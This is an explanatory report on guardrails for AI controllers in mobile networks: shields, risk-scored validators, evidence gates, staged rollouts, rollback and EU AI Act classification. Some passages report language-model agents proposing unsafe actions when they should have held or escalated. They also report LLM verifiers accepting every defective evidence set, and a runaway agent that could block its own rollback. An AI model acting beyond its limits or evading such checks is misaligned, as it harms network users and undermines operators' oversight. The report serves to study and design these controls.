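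Basaran and Dressler compared four controllers on the same data, which covered steady traffic, a burst of latency-critical traffic, a change in radio conditions and corrupted measurements.

| Controller | Latency-critical violations | 99th-percentile delay | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 2.05% | 5.34 ms | 132.25 Mbps |
| One agent, no shield | 7.30% | 77.69 ms | 133.77 Mbps |
| Two agents, no shield | 1.66% | 3.43 ms | 132.75 Mbps |
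| Two agents with VeriRAN | 0.40% | 2.43 ms | 130.32 Mbps |

In the poster's table, the shield reduced violations by about three quarters and throughput by 1.8% compared with the same two agents without a shield. This contradicts the claim in the poster's text that the shield eliminates violations. If each violation lasts one second, the latency-critical slice still misses its target for about 14 seconds per hour, down from 60.

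Most operators would accept that trade-off, but the result is weaker evidence for shields than it looks. The controllers worked from recorded conditions, and a formula calculated the delay and throughput that each choice would have produced. The score for unfamiliar conditions, which triggers the shield, was also an input to that formula. The shield was therefore responding to a number that partly determined the outcome, and it wouldn't have such a direct signal in a real network.

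The fixed shares also beat VeriRAN on throughput and had far fewer violations than the single agent, so an operator might ask what the agents add. Basaran and Dressler report that the shield blocked 7.53% of actions and clipped 42.60%. If these are percentages of all proposed actions, the shield changed about half of them. A shield that intervenes this often makes many of the control decisions, so its rules should get as much tuning and testing as the agents.

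Another kind of shield uses past decisions as its fallback. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents DeRAN, which first corrects simple violations, for example by scaling down shares that exceed the total capacity. If the corrected action still seems too likely to harm service, DeRAN replaces it with the decision that worked in the most similar conditions on record. This should waste less capacity than one fixed fallback, but its safety depends on how similar those conditions are, and in a rare emergency there may be no close match.

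### Matching the check to the risk

VeriRAN applies the same rules to every proposal, whereas Sharma's proposed framework, Guard Rail Validation (published in July 2026), scores each decision to determine which kind of check it gets. The score is a weighted sum over six dimensions. For the order to switch off cell 12, it is calculated as follows.

| Dimension | Scale | Weight | Cell 12 | Points |
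|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the action | 1 (one element) to 4 (whole network) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Type of action | 0 (read) to 4 (shut down) | 1 | 3 (deactivate) | 3 |
| Service affected | 1 (sensors) to 4 (emergency) | 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Autonomy of the agent | 0 (advisory) to 2 (autonomous) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 0 (immediate) to 2 (irreversible) | 1 | 1 (delayed) | 1 |
| Recent pattern | 0 (normal) to 2 (oscillating or burst) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
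| Total | | | | 13 |

The management system itself looks up the type of action and doesn't rely on the agent's description. A compromised agent therefore can't avoid the check by labelling a shutdown as a read.

A score of 13 just reaches the critical level, where three validators check the decision independently. A validator may be a set of rules, a lookup of network data or another AI model. Two of the three must normally approve the decision, but decisions affecting emergency services need all three. In Sharma's walkthrough, one validator approves the order because the cell carries no load. The other two reject it because the cell is the only source of emergency coverage. The framework blocks the order and notifies the operator.

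Suppose the operator's database wrongly lists cell 12 as serving only sensors, such as water meters. The service dimension drops from 4 to 1, which lowers the total by 4.5 points to 8.5. The table shows the result for each possible record.

| Level | Score | Check | Record of cell 12 that leads here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–4 | carry out the order and log it | none |
| Medium | 5–8 | compare with fixed bounds | sensors (8.5) |
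| High | 9–12 | one independent validator | mobile data (10) or low-latency traffic (11.5) |
| Critical | 13 or more | three validators | emergency (13) |

A score of 8.5 falls between two published bands, but the algorithm treats anything from 5 up to 9 as medium, so no validator would review the order. The bounds check tests whether values are in range, whether they are changing too fast, and whether the action breaks a hard constraint, such as a minimum number of cells per area. That constraint could still protect cell 12 if the operator has defined it. If the setting has no bound, the check counts as passed and the log records a note.

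The wrong record gives the rApp no reason to keep the cell on, and it also removes the validators that would have flagged the order. An operator could reduce this risk by taking the service record from a source the rApp does not use, or by rating any order that switches off a cell at least high.

The correct record also leaves little room for error. If the operator classed waking a cell as immediate, the score would be 12 and a single validator would decide. With the validators in Sharma's walkthrough, the outcome would then depend on which one the framework happened to select.

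Missing validators can also weaken the check. Under one of Sharma's rules, a high-level decision falls back to the bounds check if there aren't enough sufficiently different validators. Under another, high and critical decisions must go to the operator when no validators are available. Sending the decision to a person is safer for something like emergency coverage, so an operator adopting the framework should apply the second rule in both situations.

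Guard Rail Validation is a proposal that has not had a field trial. Sharma reports no measurements of its speed, its false alarms or how many decisions would fall at each level. Small changes in the weights can move a decision from one level to another, so Sharma recommends running the framework in log-only mode until the operator has calibrated it. The framework checks for contradictory orders only when they are for the same element, so it misses most conflicts between controllers.

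### Whether the evidence still holds

A correct score can go out of date between approval and execution. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) addresses this with a gate that can allow a proposal, refuse it, or request more evidence. Its example is also a proposal by an AI to put a cell to sleep. The proposal doesn't state whether the neighbouring cells have spare capacity, so the gate has to request that evidence. Before the evidence arrives, another AI may change the same cells to protect a different service.

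The gate rejects an energy-saving proposal based on information more than 30 seconds old. It also rejects any action that should be reversible but comes without a valid way to reverse it. When it approves a proposal, it records the version numbers of the settings involved and checks them again immediately before release. If another program has changed a setting in the meantime, the approval lapses.

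In an emulated radio network, Liu and colleagues made such a change just before release. The gate refused the action in all 13 valid trials with the change and let through all 13 actions in which nothing had changed. Refused requests need a follow-up, or useful work is lost. When the controller immediately resent refused requests, the share of requests delivered on time rose from 77.3% to 89.9%.

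This would only partly solve the earlier problem in which cell 12's neighbour fails at 02:03, two minutes before the cell goes to sleep. Version numbers advance when software writes a setting, so a power failure alone would not change them. The recheck would catch the failure only if the monitoring system recorded it as a new version of the neighbour's state.

Language-model agents often fail to notice such problems. *WirelessOpsAgent* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark built from 200 tasks in each of three areas (radio calculations, dividing capacity among slices, and handing phones from one cell to another). It leaves the questions unchanged but varies the supporting measurements in five ways, with 120 cases each: altered names or units, stale or out-of-order data, unavailable sources, conflicting sources, and mixtures of these.

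The agent must solve the task and also choose what to do with its answer. The choices are easiest to see with cell 12:

- Apply, if every required record is current and consistent.
- Hold, if the neighbour's status is too old and a new reading is due.
- Retry, if the system that reports the neighbour's status is temporarily down.
- Escalate to a person, if two databases disagree about whether cell 12 is a booster.

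The right choice was to apply in 200 cases, hold in 100, retry in 100 and escalate in 200, so an agent that refuses everything or applies everything scores badly. A calculated value is considered as old as its oldest input, which stops an agent from treating a new calculation on old data as fresh.

WirelessOpsAgent, the team's own design, adds these checks to a language model. Ordinary software links each part of the model's answer to the measurements behind it and checks their names, units, sources, ages and consistency. It repairs what it safely can, for example by converting gigabits to megabits, and recalculates only the values that depend on the repair. It then applies fixed rules to choose the action. The team compared WirelessOpsAgent with a single direct answer, an existing wireless agent with the rules added to its instructions, and an agent that uses tools to criticise its own work.

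| Language model | Unsafe applications, safest alternative | Unsafe applications, WirelessOpsAgent | Permitted actions completed safely, best alternative | Permitted actions completed safely, WirelessOpsAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18.7% | 7.8% | 25.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 17.2% | 22.0% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 66.0% |

WirelessOpsAgent chose the right action in 97% to 98% of cases, compared with 71% for the best alternative. Its language models would have been dangerous on their own, because they proposed to go ahead in 86% to 92% of the 400 cases where the right choice was to wait, retry or escalate. The software blocked all of those proposals.

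A scoring flaw made WirelessOpsAgent look worse than it was. Lu and colleagues found that the scorer treated harmless differences between sources as conflicts. With GPT-5.4-mini, this error accounted for 39 of the 47 applications marked unsafe. In the other four groups, WirelessOpsAgent made 8 unsafe applications in 480 cases, compared with 89 for the self-critical agent. It also safely completed 145 of the 160 permitted actions in those groups (91%).

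However, the benchmark favours WirelessOpsAgent in a way that is harder to correct, because the rules that generated the right answers are nearly the same as the rules the system uses to choose its action. The other methods received the rules as text, so the experiment mainly shows that software follows written rules more reliably than a language model does. It doesn't show that these are the right rules for a live network.

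Removing either the component that checks the evidence or the one that enforces the result raised unsafe applications to about 69%. Without repairs, only about a quarter of permitted actions went through safely, so a gate that detects problems but can't fix trivial ones would block a lot of good work.

The benchmark contains no live network, and it assumes that the labels on the data are truthful.

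### How much checking fits in the time available

Asking three validators takes longer than comparing a number with a limit, so the speed of the control loop determines which checks an operator can use. Suppose a loop has 100 milliseconds, and measuring, deciding and acting take 85 of them, leaving 15 for the gate. At ten decisions a second, a gate that usually takes 5 milliseconds but takes 40 in one decision out of a hundred would miss its deadline about every ten seconds, even though its average time is well under 15 milliseconds. Of the 139 families of papers that Li and colleagues reviewed, only nine reported how long the slowest 5% of decisions took, and four reported how often decisions met their deadline.

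Too much checking can disrupt service. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) warns that excessive policy checks could make the fast controller exceed its time limit, which would have the same effect as an attack that overloads the controller.

| Time for the loop | Checks that can fit | What the operator must prepare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | value ranges, step limits, minimum shares, a list of permitted actions, a Simplex threshold | the limits and the list |
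| 1 second | a complete shield like VeriRAN, the age and consistency of data already at hand, a search for a similar past decision | safe fallback shares, a store of past decisions |
| 1 minute | fresh evidence from neighbouring cells, a version check before release, validators, a language model's review | access to other systems, validators that differ from the AI |
| 1 hour | verification of a large network's forwarding, new proofs for a small controller, a person's review | a complete specification, trained staff |

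Some of these placements rest on measurements. The search for loops in Stanford's whole network took minutes, so it belongs in the slowest row, but VeriFlow's checks of single changes would fit in the fastest. The version check by Liu and colleagues took up to 1.6 seconds in 99% of cases, which is too slow for a one-second loop, at least on the small computer they used. VeriRAN runs in a one-second loop, but Basaran and Dressler don't report how much of that second the shield uses. The shield does so little arithmetic that it would probably fit in 10 milliseconds if the measurements arrived in time.

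A review by a language model belongs in the slower loops. Bimo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Contract-based Agentic Intent Framework for Network Slicing in O-RAN*, had a small language model turn an operator's request into a structured contract, which a larger model then checked and sent back for correction. The pair got 499 of 500 requests right, while the larger model alone got 484. The pair was faster on requests spread over three or more messages, but on single-message requests it took 11.8 seconds and the larger model alone took 8.5. The extra seconds on single-message requests hardly matter for a setting that will last an hour, but either version is too slow for a fast controller.

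A slow check can still help a fast loop if it runs in advance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* places formal verification of a controller in the slow RIC and runtime shields in the fast one. Sharma's framework has a similar split. The fast controller compares each action with a stored set of bounds and passes anything outside them to the slow controller for a full check. It looks for suspicious patterns only after acting, so it can raise an alert but can't prevent the harm.

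Operators also have to decide what happens when a check doesn't finish in time. Refusing the action is the natural choice for cell 12, which then stays awake. But refusing to hand a moving phone to another cell may drop the call. In *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026), only the slow loop uses a language model. If the model doesn't respond, the fast controller continues with the last plan that passed validation.

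That arrangement becomes less reliable as the plan ages. If an hourly check lists the cells that the fast gate allows to sleep, a neighbouring cell's failure alarm should immediately remove the affected cells from that list.

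## Limiting each change, measuring its effect and undoing it

A gate can block only the mistakes its rules describe, using the data available at that moment. Reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, assume that some bad changes will get past every advance check. They put most of their effort into making each change small, measuring its effect on real users, and reversing it quickly if the measurements get worse.

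Their main argument is that nobody can build a test network that matches the real one. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter by its reliability engineers, traces most of the company's incidents to new software or configuration and reports that some defects appear only under real traffic. Mobile networks are even harder to copy. *Reflection*, by Qureshi, Mahimkar and colleagues, examined about 250 settings on 8,000 base stations of a large US operator and found 747 different combinations. A laboratory would need 747 setups to test a change on all of them, and more to cover differences in traffic, terrain and phones.

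An advantage of this approach over proof is that it can catch a harm nobody specified in advance, as long as the harm affects something the operator measures.

### Choosing the first group

A staged rollout starts with a small group of cells, devices or customers, known as the canary. Engineers want this group to resemble the rest of the network, so that the results apply there too, and they want a failure in it to do little damage, but these aims often conflict.

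Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects other companies' websites, gives more weight to limiting the damage. Its *Code Orange* (2026) describes a system that sends changes to free-plan customers first and to the most critical groups more slowly.

Mobile operators have less choice, because any base station may have to carry an emergency call. Qureshi and colleagues, some of whom worked at AT&T, describe field trials in which an operator with 10,000 base stations might test a change on only 100. Staff usually pick busy stations, where they expect problems to appear and where measurements are steadier. But the same upgrade can help one station and not another for reasons unrelated to traffic. The researchers' method therefore starts with stations whose settings differ as much as possible, using three for each combination of settings. This first round uses 70% of the test stations, and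 the rest are used to test the settings that seem to matter. With 100 test stations, the first round would cover about 23 combinations. In tests on a year of the operator's data, 1% to 1.5% of stations were enough to identify the main settings behind a fall in performance.

An operator could use staged rollout for a policy such as "put empty cells to sleep at night", as long as the first group included rural valleys as well as city centres. But it can't stage the order to cell 12, because there is no group smaller than one cell to try it on first.

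### Finding a fair comparison

Google's engineers consider it risky to measure a change's effect by comparing the same cells before and after it, because so much else changes over time. A release on Monday, for example, would be compared with the weekend.

Fast automation makes the problem worse. In *Quantifying the Service Performance Impact of Self-Organizing Network Actions*, Roy, Applegate and colleagues point out that self-organising software may adjust the same cell towers several times in succession, which hides the effect of each adjustment. A change that improves coverage can also lower the average speed. In their example, a tower serves five people at 10 megabits per second while five others have no coverage. After the software tilts the antenna up to reach them, the first five get 8 megabits per second and the new five get 4, so the average falls from 10 to 6 even though twice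 as many people have service. Their tool predicts service quality from traffic, user movement and radio conditions, and treats only a shortfall from that prediction as harm.

It is better to compare the changed cells with similar unchanged cells over the same period. According to *canary analysis* (2018), Google's automated tool does this by testing whether the canary (the group that received the change) is meaningfully worse than the control group, not whether either group is healthy. Google's chapter recommends adding absolute limits, since a bad change can harm both groups at once.

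In a network, changing how some traffic is handled often affects the rest. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan et al., 2021) compared two congestion control methods that perform equally well when all traffic uses the same one. The new method appeared to be 150% faster when a few connections used it and 75% slower when most did, because the two groups were competing for the same capacity. In a trial at Netflix, other evidence showed that lowering the quality of some videos reduced congestion. The trial itself seemed to show slightly worse congestion because the unchanged videos had taken up the freed capacity.

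Sleeping cells would cause the same bias, because their users move to neighbouring cells. If those neighbours are in the control group, their service gets worse too, and the comparison shows little difference. The operator should therefore measure each sleeping cell together with its neighbours and choose control cells further away. Alternatively, the operator could run a switchback experiment, which alternates a whole area between the old and new settings. Spang and colleagues recommend this design for small trials.

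Two versions of a controller that run side by side must also be kept from sending conflicting commands to the same base station. *MANATEE* (2026), a test platform for xApps, lets both versions run and prevents these conflicts.

### How many cells, and for how long

Suppose an operator gives a new AI controller charge of handovers in a few cells. Calls there normally drop 0.5% of the time, and the operator wants to notice a rise to 0.7%. The number of calls needed in each group is about

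n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here, p₁ is 0.005 and p₂ is 0.007. Setting z₁ to 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and setting z₂ to 1.282 gives a 90% chance of noticing a real rise. With these values, n = 8.57 × 0.01193 / 0.000004, or about 25,500 calls. The table assumes that each cell carries 400 calls a day and serves 300 people.

| Cells in the first group | Time needed | Users exposed | Extra dropped calls at 0.7% |
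|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 days | 3,000 | 51 |
| 50 | 1.3 days | 15,000 | 51 |
| 100 | 15 hours | 30,000 | 51 |

The last column never changes, because the number of extra dropped calls depends only on how many calls the test needs. A small first group is still worthwhile because the change may be much worse than expected. If it drops every call and staff take 15 minutes to react, a trial in 10 cells loses about 42 calls and one in 100 cells loses about 420. Staff can also detect a failure that bad after a handful of calls. The operator could therefore test the change in 10 cells for an hour to look for severe failures, then in 100 cells for two full days to look for the small rise in dropped calls. Google's engineers also suggest starting with the clearest signs of trouble and leaving subtler measurements for later, larger stages.

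Using many more unchanged cells helps too. With a very large control group, the canary needs only about 12,400 calls.

The formula assumes that every call is equally likely to be dropped, but some cells always drop more calls than others. If cells' usual rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the averages of two groups of ten will typically differ by about 0.09 points by chance, however long the trial lasts. That is nearly half the rise the operator is looking for. To correct for this, the operator can calculate how much each cell's rate has changed since before the trial and compare the changes between the two groups.

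### When to stop and when to widen

A stop rule states which measurement ends the rollout and at what value. According to *Code Orange* (2025), each team at Cloudflare has to define the stages, the signs of success and failure, and what to do if a stage fails. The software checks each stage before starting the next. If a stage fails, the software begins the rollback itself and can alert the team.

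The rule has to use figures from the changed group alone. In Google's example, a faulty release handles 5% of traffic and fails on 20% of those requests, so the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point, which is easy to miss.

If software tests for a rise five times during the trial, using the same 5% threshold each time, the chance of a false alarm grows to about 13%, so the early tests need a stricter threshold. False alarms also become more likely as more measurements are watched. With twelve independent measurements, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, 46% of harmless rollouts would trigger at least one false alarm. Google's engineers suggest using no more than about a dozen measurements, and warn that operators may ignore or switch off a process that raises too many false alarms.

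The AI must also stay the same during the trial. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats any version that appears during a trial as a new candidate, unless a separately justified method covers continuous learning. Without such a method, a controller that retrains every night could never complete the ten-cell trial above, which takes almost a week.

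### What rollback can't undo

The simplest kind of rollback saves a device's configuration before a change and restores it to undo the change. This works well for a transmit power or a filter, but less well once other changes depend on the first. For example, an AI might put forty cells to sleep, and an engineer might then retune their neighbours to compensate. Waking the cells would combine their old settings with the neighbours' new ones, which nobody has tested together.

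Restoring a setting also doesn't restore anything that the change deleted. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an outage in which stopping a faulty clean-up program took 50 minutes. Full recovery took more than four hours longer, partly because engineers had to rebuild settings that the program had deleted.

An operator can identify such actions in advance. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools that AI agents use into five levels of reversibility. In recorded runs, a gate based on these levels stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks, while a rule that only separated reading from writing stopped it in 18. The gate added nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs. Most network tools would need their own ratings, since the experiments on recovery used files, databases and browsers.

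Rollback ends an outage, but it can't undo harm that happened before anyone could react, such as a failed emergency call. Comms Council UK (2026) reports that the British regulator Ofcom expects operators to consider "user-hours lost", the number of customers affected multiplied by the duration. A fault that takes 15 minutes to find and reverse causes 750 lost user-hours in ten cells with 300 users each, and 750,000 in 10,000 such cells.

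A change can also cut the operator's connection to the equipment, so that a rollback command never arrives. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes a solution in which the device applies the new configuration provisionally and automatically restores the old one unless it receives confirmation within a set time, ten minutes by default. Hansford (2013), in *RFC Errata*, quotes the same rule from the 2011 standard for NETCONF, a protocol for configuring network devices.

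The agent should confirm a change only after testing the services that the change could affect. The overly broad camera filter blocked phones from the emergency server but did not affect the agent's own connection to router B, so an agent that confirmed as soon as it could reconnect would have made the filter permanent.

Engineers need access to their tools as well as to the devices. During both of Cloudflare's outages in late 2025, its security systems delayed staff who were trying to fix the problem. The company has since set up backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 people practiced using it in April 2026.

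Effects that no measurement shows are the hardest to reverse. Performance faults often appear only under heavy load, so a trial between midnight and 5 a.m. may miss them. A trial can also miss rare failures. If an operator puts ten cells to sleep each night for six nights without an incident, it can be 95% confident only that failures occur on fewer than about one cell-night in 20.

Cell 12 would pass even a long trial. Operators commonly track the share of call attempts that connect, the share of calls that end normally, and data speed. A phone with no signal makes no attempt that the network can count, so none of these figures falls when the valley loses coverage. The operator would need to test coverage directly, for example with a fixed test phone in the valley.

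### Checking that the change did what it should

User measurements may show harm, but they don't show whether the change achieved its goal. This matters when software marks a job finished, because the next step may be to move traffic or remove a backup path. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, September 2026) presents EvidenceNet, a system for deciding when a job is finished. Its AI agents plan and configure, but they can't mark their own work complete.

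The system is designed for networks in which each agent controls only some of the devices. Two routers can exchange routes only if each recognises the other. Router A may accept a command even if router B isn't set up to match, so somebody has to check both.

Each task comes with a completion contract, which lists the observations that would together prove success. For each observation, the contract names the router to ask, the exact query, the test the answer must pass, and a rule about its age. After the change, trusted software called the broker has the queries run and labels each answer with its source and the network's current version number. Every successful configuration command raises that number, which makes all earlier observations out of date. EvidenceNet accepts the work only if:

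- the broker holds an answer for every item in the contract
- each answer comes from the right router and query, and matches the broker's record
- no configuration command has succeeded since the broker collected the answers
- every answer passes its test, and related answers agree
- a language model, acting as verifier, finds that the evidence supports each item and recommends acceptance

The verifier can block acceptance but can't overrule a failed test.

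Zhang and colleagues first replayed 45 sets of agents' commands on small networks of software routers. A separate evaluator found that 32 sets achieved the goal and 13 did not, and EvidenceNet's decisions matched the evaluator's in all 45 cases. A method given only the record of executed commands accepted none of the 45 sets. This comparison provides little information about EvidenceNet's rules, because the other method had no observations of the result.

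The next experiment tested the rules more directly by giving EvidenceNet misleading evidence. It compared EvidenceNet with a check that used the content of the evidence but not its source or age.

| Evidence supplied | Accepted by content check | Accepted by EvidenceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| From the wrong router | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Swapped for another record | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
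| Collected before a fault | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Collected after the fault | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

EvidenceNet made the same decisions with the verifier switched off, so the fixed rules did all the work.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for defects that the verifier might catch but the rules would miss. They made 24 altered sets of evidence, each with one visible defect: an outdated snapshot, output from a query that wasn't in the contract, a reading that a later one contradicted, or a monitoring summary presented as raw output. Two verifiers, based on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged each set three times and accepted all 24 every time. A short rule-based checker rejected all 24 and accepted the six sound sets.

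The checker had an advantage because the researchers wrote it for exactly these four defects, and stronger models might do better. But the two verifiers made the same mistakes, so their agreement was no evidence that the work was sound. An operator who used language models for all three of Sharma's validators could have the same problem. Once engineers know about a type of defect, they should write a rule for it.

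The last experiment tested repair. The researchers introduced three faults, each on one router: a wrong identifier for a neighbouring network, a filter attached incorrectly, and a wrong network type in the internal routing settings. They ran each fault three times with repair and three times without. All nine runs without repair failed, and all nine succeeded when agents could use the failed observations to attempt one round of repairs.

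Every repair sent commands to all three routers, although only one was known to need fixing. Some of these commands may only have repeated existing settings, but each extra router gives a repair another chance to go wrong. The prototype has no staged rollout or rollback to limit that risk. Zhang and colleagues suggest authorising a specific list of routers and commands for each repair, then rechecking everything the repair could have affected.

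EvidenceNet also assumes that routers report truthfully and that every change passes through its own software. It waits a fixed time for routes to settle, which doesn't prove that they have settled. Its single version number would be impractical in a busy network. During a winter storm, the software managing T-Mobile's network made an adjustment about every nine seconds on average. At that rate, evidence might expire before EvidenceNet's broker finished collecting it. Tracking which changes affect which observations would help, but the researchers haven't tested this.

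### When no person is watching the rollout

In advisory mode, an engineer can watch the graphs and stop a change that looks wrong, even if no rule covers it. Under automatic execution, software has to stop the change without an engineer. Bilal and colleagues therefore say that stop rules must be explicit and mechanically enforceable. The software that enforces them also needs permission to block the agent's commands without the agent's cooperation.

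*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair a production cloud network at Microsoft. The system limits how often the agents act and how many devices they affect at once. It blocks any action that could affect too much of the network and reverses an action if health measurements get worse. If an agent fails too often at one kind of incident, it loses authority for that kind, and a general rise in failures can return the whole system to advisory mode. Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood incidents, fewer than 5% of cases involve an unnecessary repair, and none of those repairs visibly affected customers. This is useful evidence from a real network, but without the number of incidents it doesn't show how rare serious failures are.

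Slow human approval used to limit the number and rate of changes by accident. Operators now need to set those limits deliberately, and they should calculate them. Suppose an operator allows up to 3,000 users at a time to be on settings whose effects nobody has yet checked. At 300 users per cell, the AI can change ten cells at once. If gross failures show up within half an hour, it can change 20 cells an hour and cover a network of 10,000 cells in about three weeks. If it had to wait 6.4 days after each batch to rule out the small rise in dropped calls, the same rollout would take more than 17 years. Operators should therefore base the limit on how long gross failures take to appear, and measure small effects in a larger trial.

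A limit of 20 changes an hour would have blocked most of the storm adjustments, which averaged 417 an hour. Operators need a separate, higher limit for restoring lost coverage. Rollbacks shouldn't count towards either limit, because a runaway agent could otherwise reach the limit and prevent its own changes from being undone.

Finally, the log has to record what an engineer would otherwise remember about what happened. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends recording identifiers for the old and new versions, the start and end of the trial, how much traffic it affected, the measurements and alerts, the reason for any rollback, and any other steps taken to repair the damage. For cell 12, the log would also need the neighbour's status that the AI was using when it gave the order, because the database may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

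## The view that outsiders must be able to verify the operator's claims

The approvers, verifiers, gates and stop rules described so far all belong to the operator or its suppliers, and most figures on how well they work come from the same companies. Supporters of outside scrutiny accept these checks but want someone independent to confirm that they work.

Their main argument is economic. In an outage, the operator loses some revenue and perhaps some customers, while shops can't take card payments and someone in the valley can't call an ambulance. Suppose a better gate would cost €1 million a year and prevent outages that cost the operator €600,000 and everyone else €5 million. Society would gain €4.6 million a year, but the operator would lose €400,000, so even a careful operator might decline to buy the gate.

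Competition does little to correct this because customers can't tell which network is safer. T-Mobile gave two different figures for the same storm recovery, and Microsoft reported a success rate for its repair agents without giving the number of incidents. A rival with better checks would have trouble proving that they were better.

Suppose an operator claims that fewer than one sleep order in 10,000 wrongly removes coverage. To support that claim with 95% confidence, an examiner would need to check about 30,000 randomly chosen orders and find no errors. Software could rerun the operator's coverage rule on that many log entries in minutes, if the log includes the data behind each order. But if the operator's map wrongly shows a neighbour covering cell 12's area, the rerun will repeat the mistake, so the examiner also needs some independent data, such as signal measurements from the valley.

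### The duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets detailed duties that could apply to network control, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The table shows how four of the Act's articles would apply to the energy-saving rApp, assuming for now that the rApp is high-risk.

| Article | Duty | What it could mean for the rApp |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | identify foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, reduce them, and test against measures and thresholds set in advance | list lost emergency coverage as a risk and set a limit before testing |
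| 12, logging | record relevant events automatically | log each sleep order, ideally with the neighbour's status at the time |
| 14, human oversight | let people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | give trained staff a way to wake cells and suspend the rApp |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | reach a suitable level of accuracy, cope with errors and faults, and resist attacks | leave the cell on when the neighbour's record is missing or stale |

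Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a human on the loop could be enough if that person can step in early enough to affect the outcome. An engineer can wake a sleeping cell within minutes, but a person overseeing a controller that acts twenty times a second can do little except switch it off. The article also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

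The company that supplies the system does most of the examining. Annex III of the Act lists many high-risk systems, including those for critical infrastructure. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for the biometric systems on that list. A supplier of network AI would therefore assess its own product. Public authorities could then demand its documentation and test data, but no independent engineer would have to examine the rApp before an operator used it.

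Even with every duty in force, the Act would therefore only partly satisfy supporters of outside scrutiny, because it would create evidence that an outsider could inspect without ensuring that any outsider does so.

### Whether network AI is high-risk

Sharma and other engineers assume that AI which controls a network falls into the high-risk class. But the legal test is narrow. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), lists three conditions that must all hold:

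- The provider intends the system to be a "safety component".
- Its intended use is in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or a water, gas, heating or electricity supply.
- The organisation using it is a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate EU law.

Because of the third condition, the same rApp could be high-risk at one operator and not at another. An operator needn't tell its supplier that it has this status, and can instead ask for high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents.

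The first condition causes most of the difficulty. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that a system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if it has another purpose but its failure would endanger them.

The energy-saving rApp doesn't meet the first test, because its purpose is to save electricity. The European Union made this clearer in July 2026 by stating that systems intended solely for functions such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation have no safety function. But the amended definition still includes the second test. If the rApp wrongly switches off cell 12, people in the valley can't call for help, which looks like a danger to their health and safety. Sharma's assumption is reasonable on the wording of the definition alone.

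Two other texts suggest the opposite. Recital 55 of the Act, reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. A fire alarm in a data centre fits this description because the computers would run without it, but a controller that allocates radio capacity doesn't if the network can't run without it. Oddly, this means that the more a network depends on an AI controller, the harder it is to call that controller a safety component.

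The second text is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026. Its digital infrastructure examples include AI that optimises a network, predicts its load or manages trouble tickets. The Commission writes that such systems "should not be considered to have a direct safety function", and McCann FitzGerald lists them among the examples of systems that are not high-risk.

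This is the Commission's opinion, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission had also not published final guidelines by early December. The compliance company Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

Under the draft, an operator could reasonably treat the energy-saving rApp as outside the high-risk class. The operator should still write down why, covering both the rApp's purpose and what happens when it fails.

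### Acting and advising

The Commission's road-traffic examples suggest that the change from advisory mode to automatic execution, which matters a great deal to engineers, also decides the classification. The Commission classifies an AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not a platform that analyses traffic flow. One reason it gives is that the platform doesn't directly trigger changes in traffic management.

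The examples from other sectors don't follow this pattern.

| System | What happens to its output | Class in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights | takes effect directly | high-risk |
| Analyses traffic flow | informs people | not high-risk |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | informs people | high-risk |
| Warns a grid control centre of a likely outage | informs people | not high-risk |
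| Optimises a communications network | not stated | not high-risk |

Both electricity systems warn people, but they are classified differently. The Commission explains the second system's classification by saying that the system is one precaution among several and not essential for safe operation. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission says elsewhere in the draft that human involvement doesn't prevent a high-risk classification, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose.

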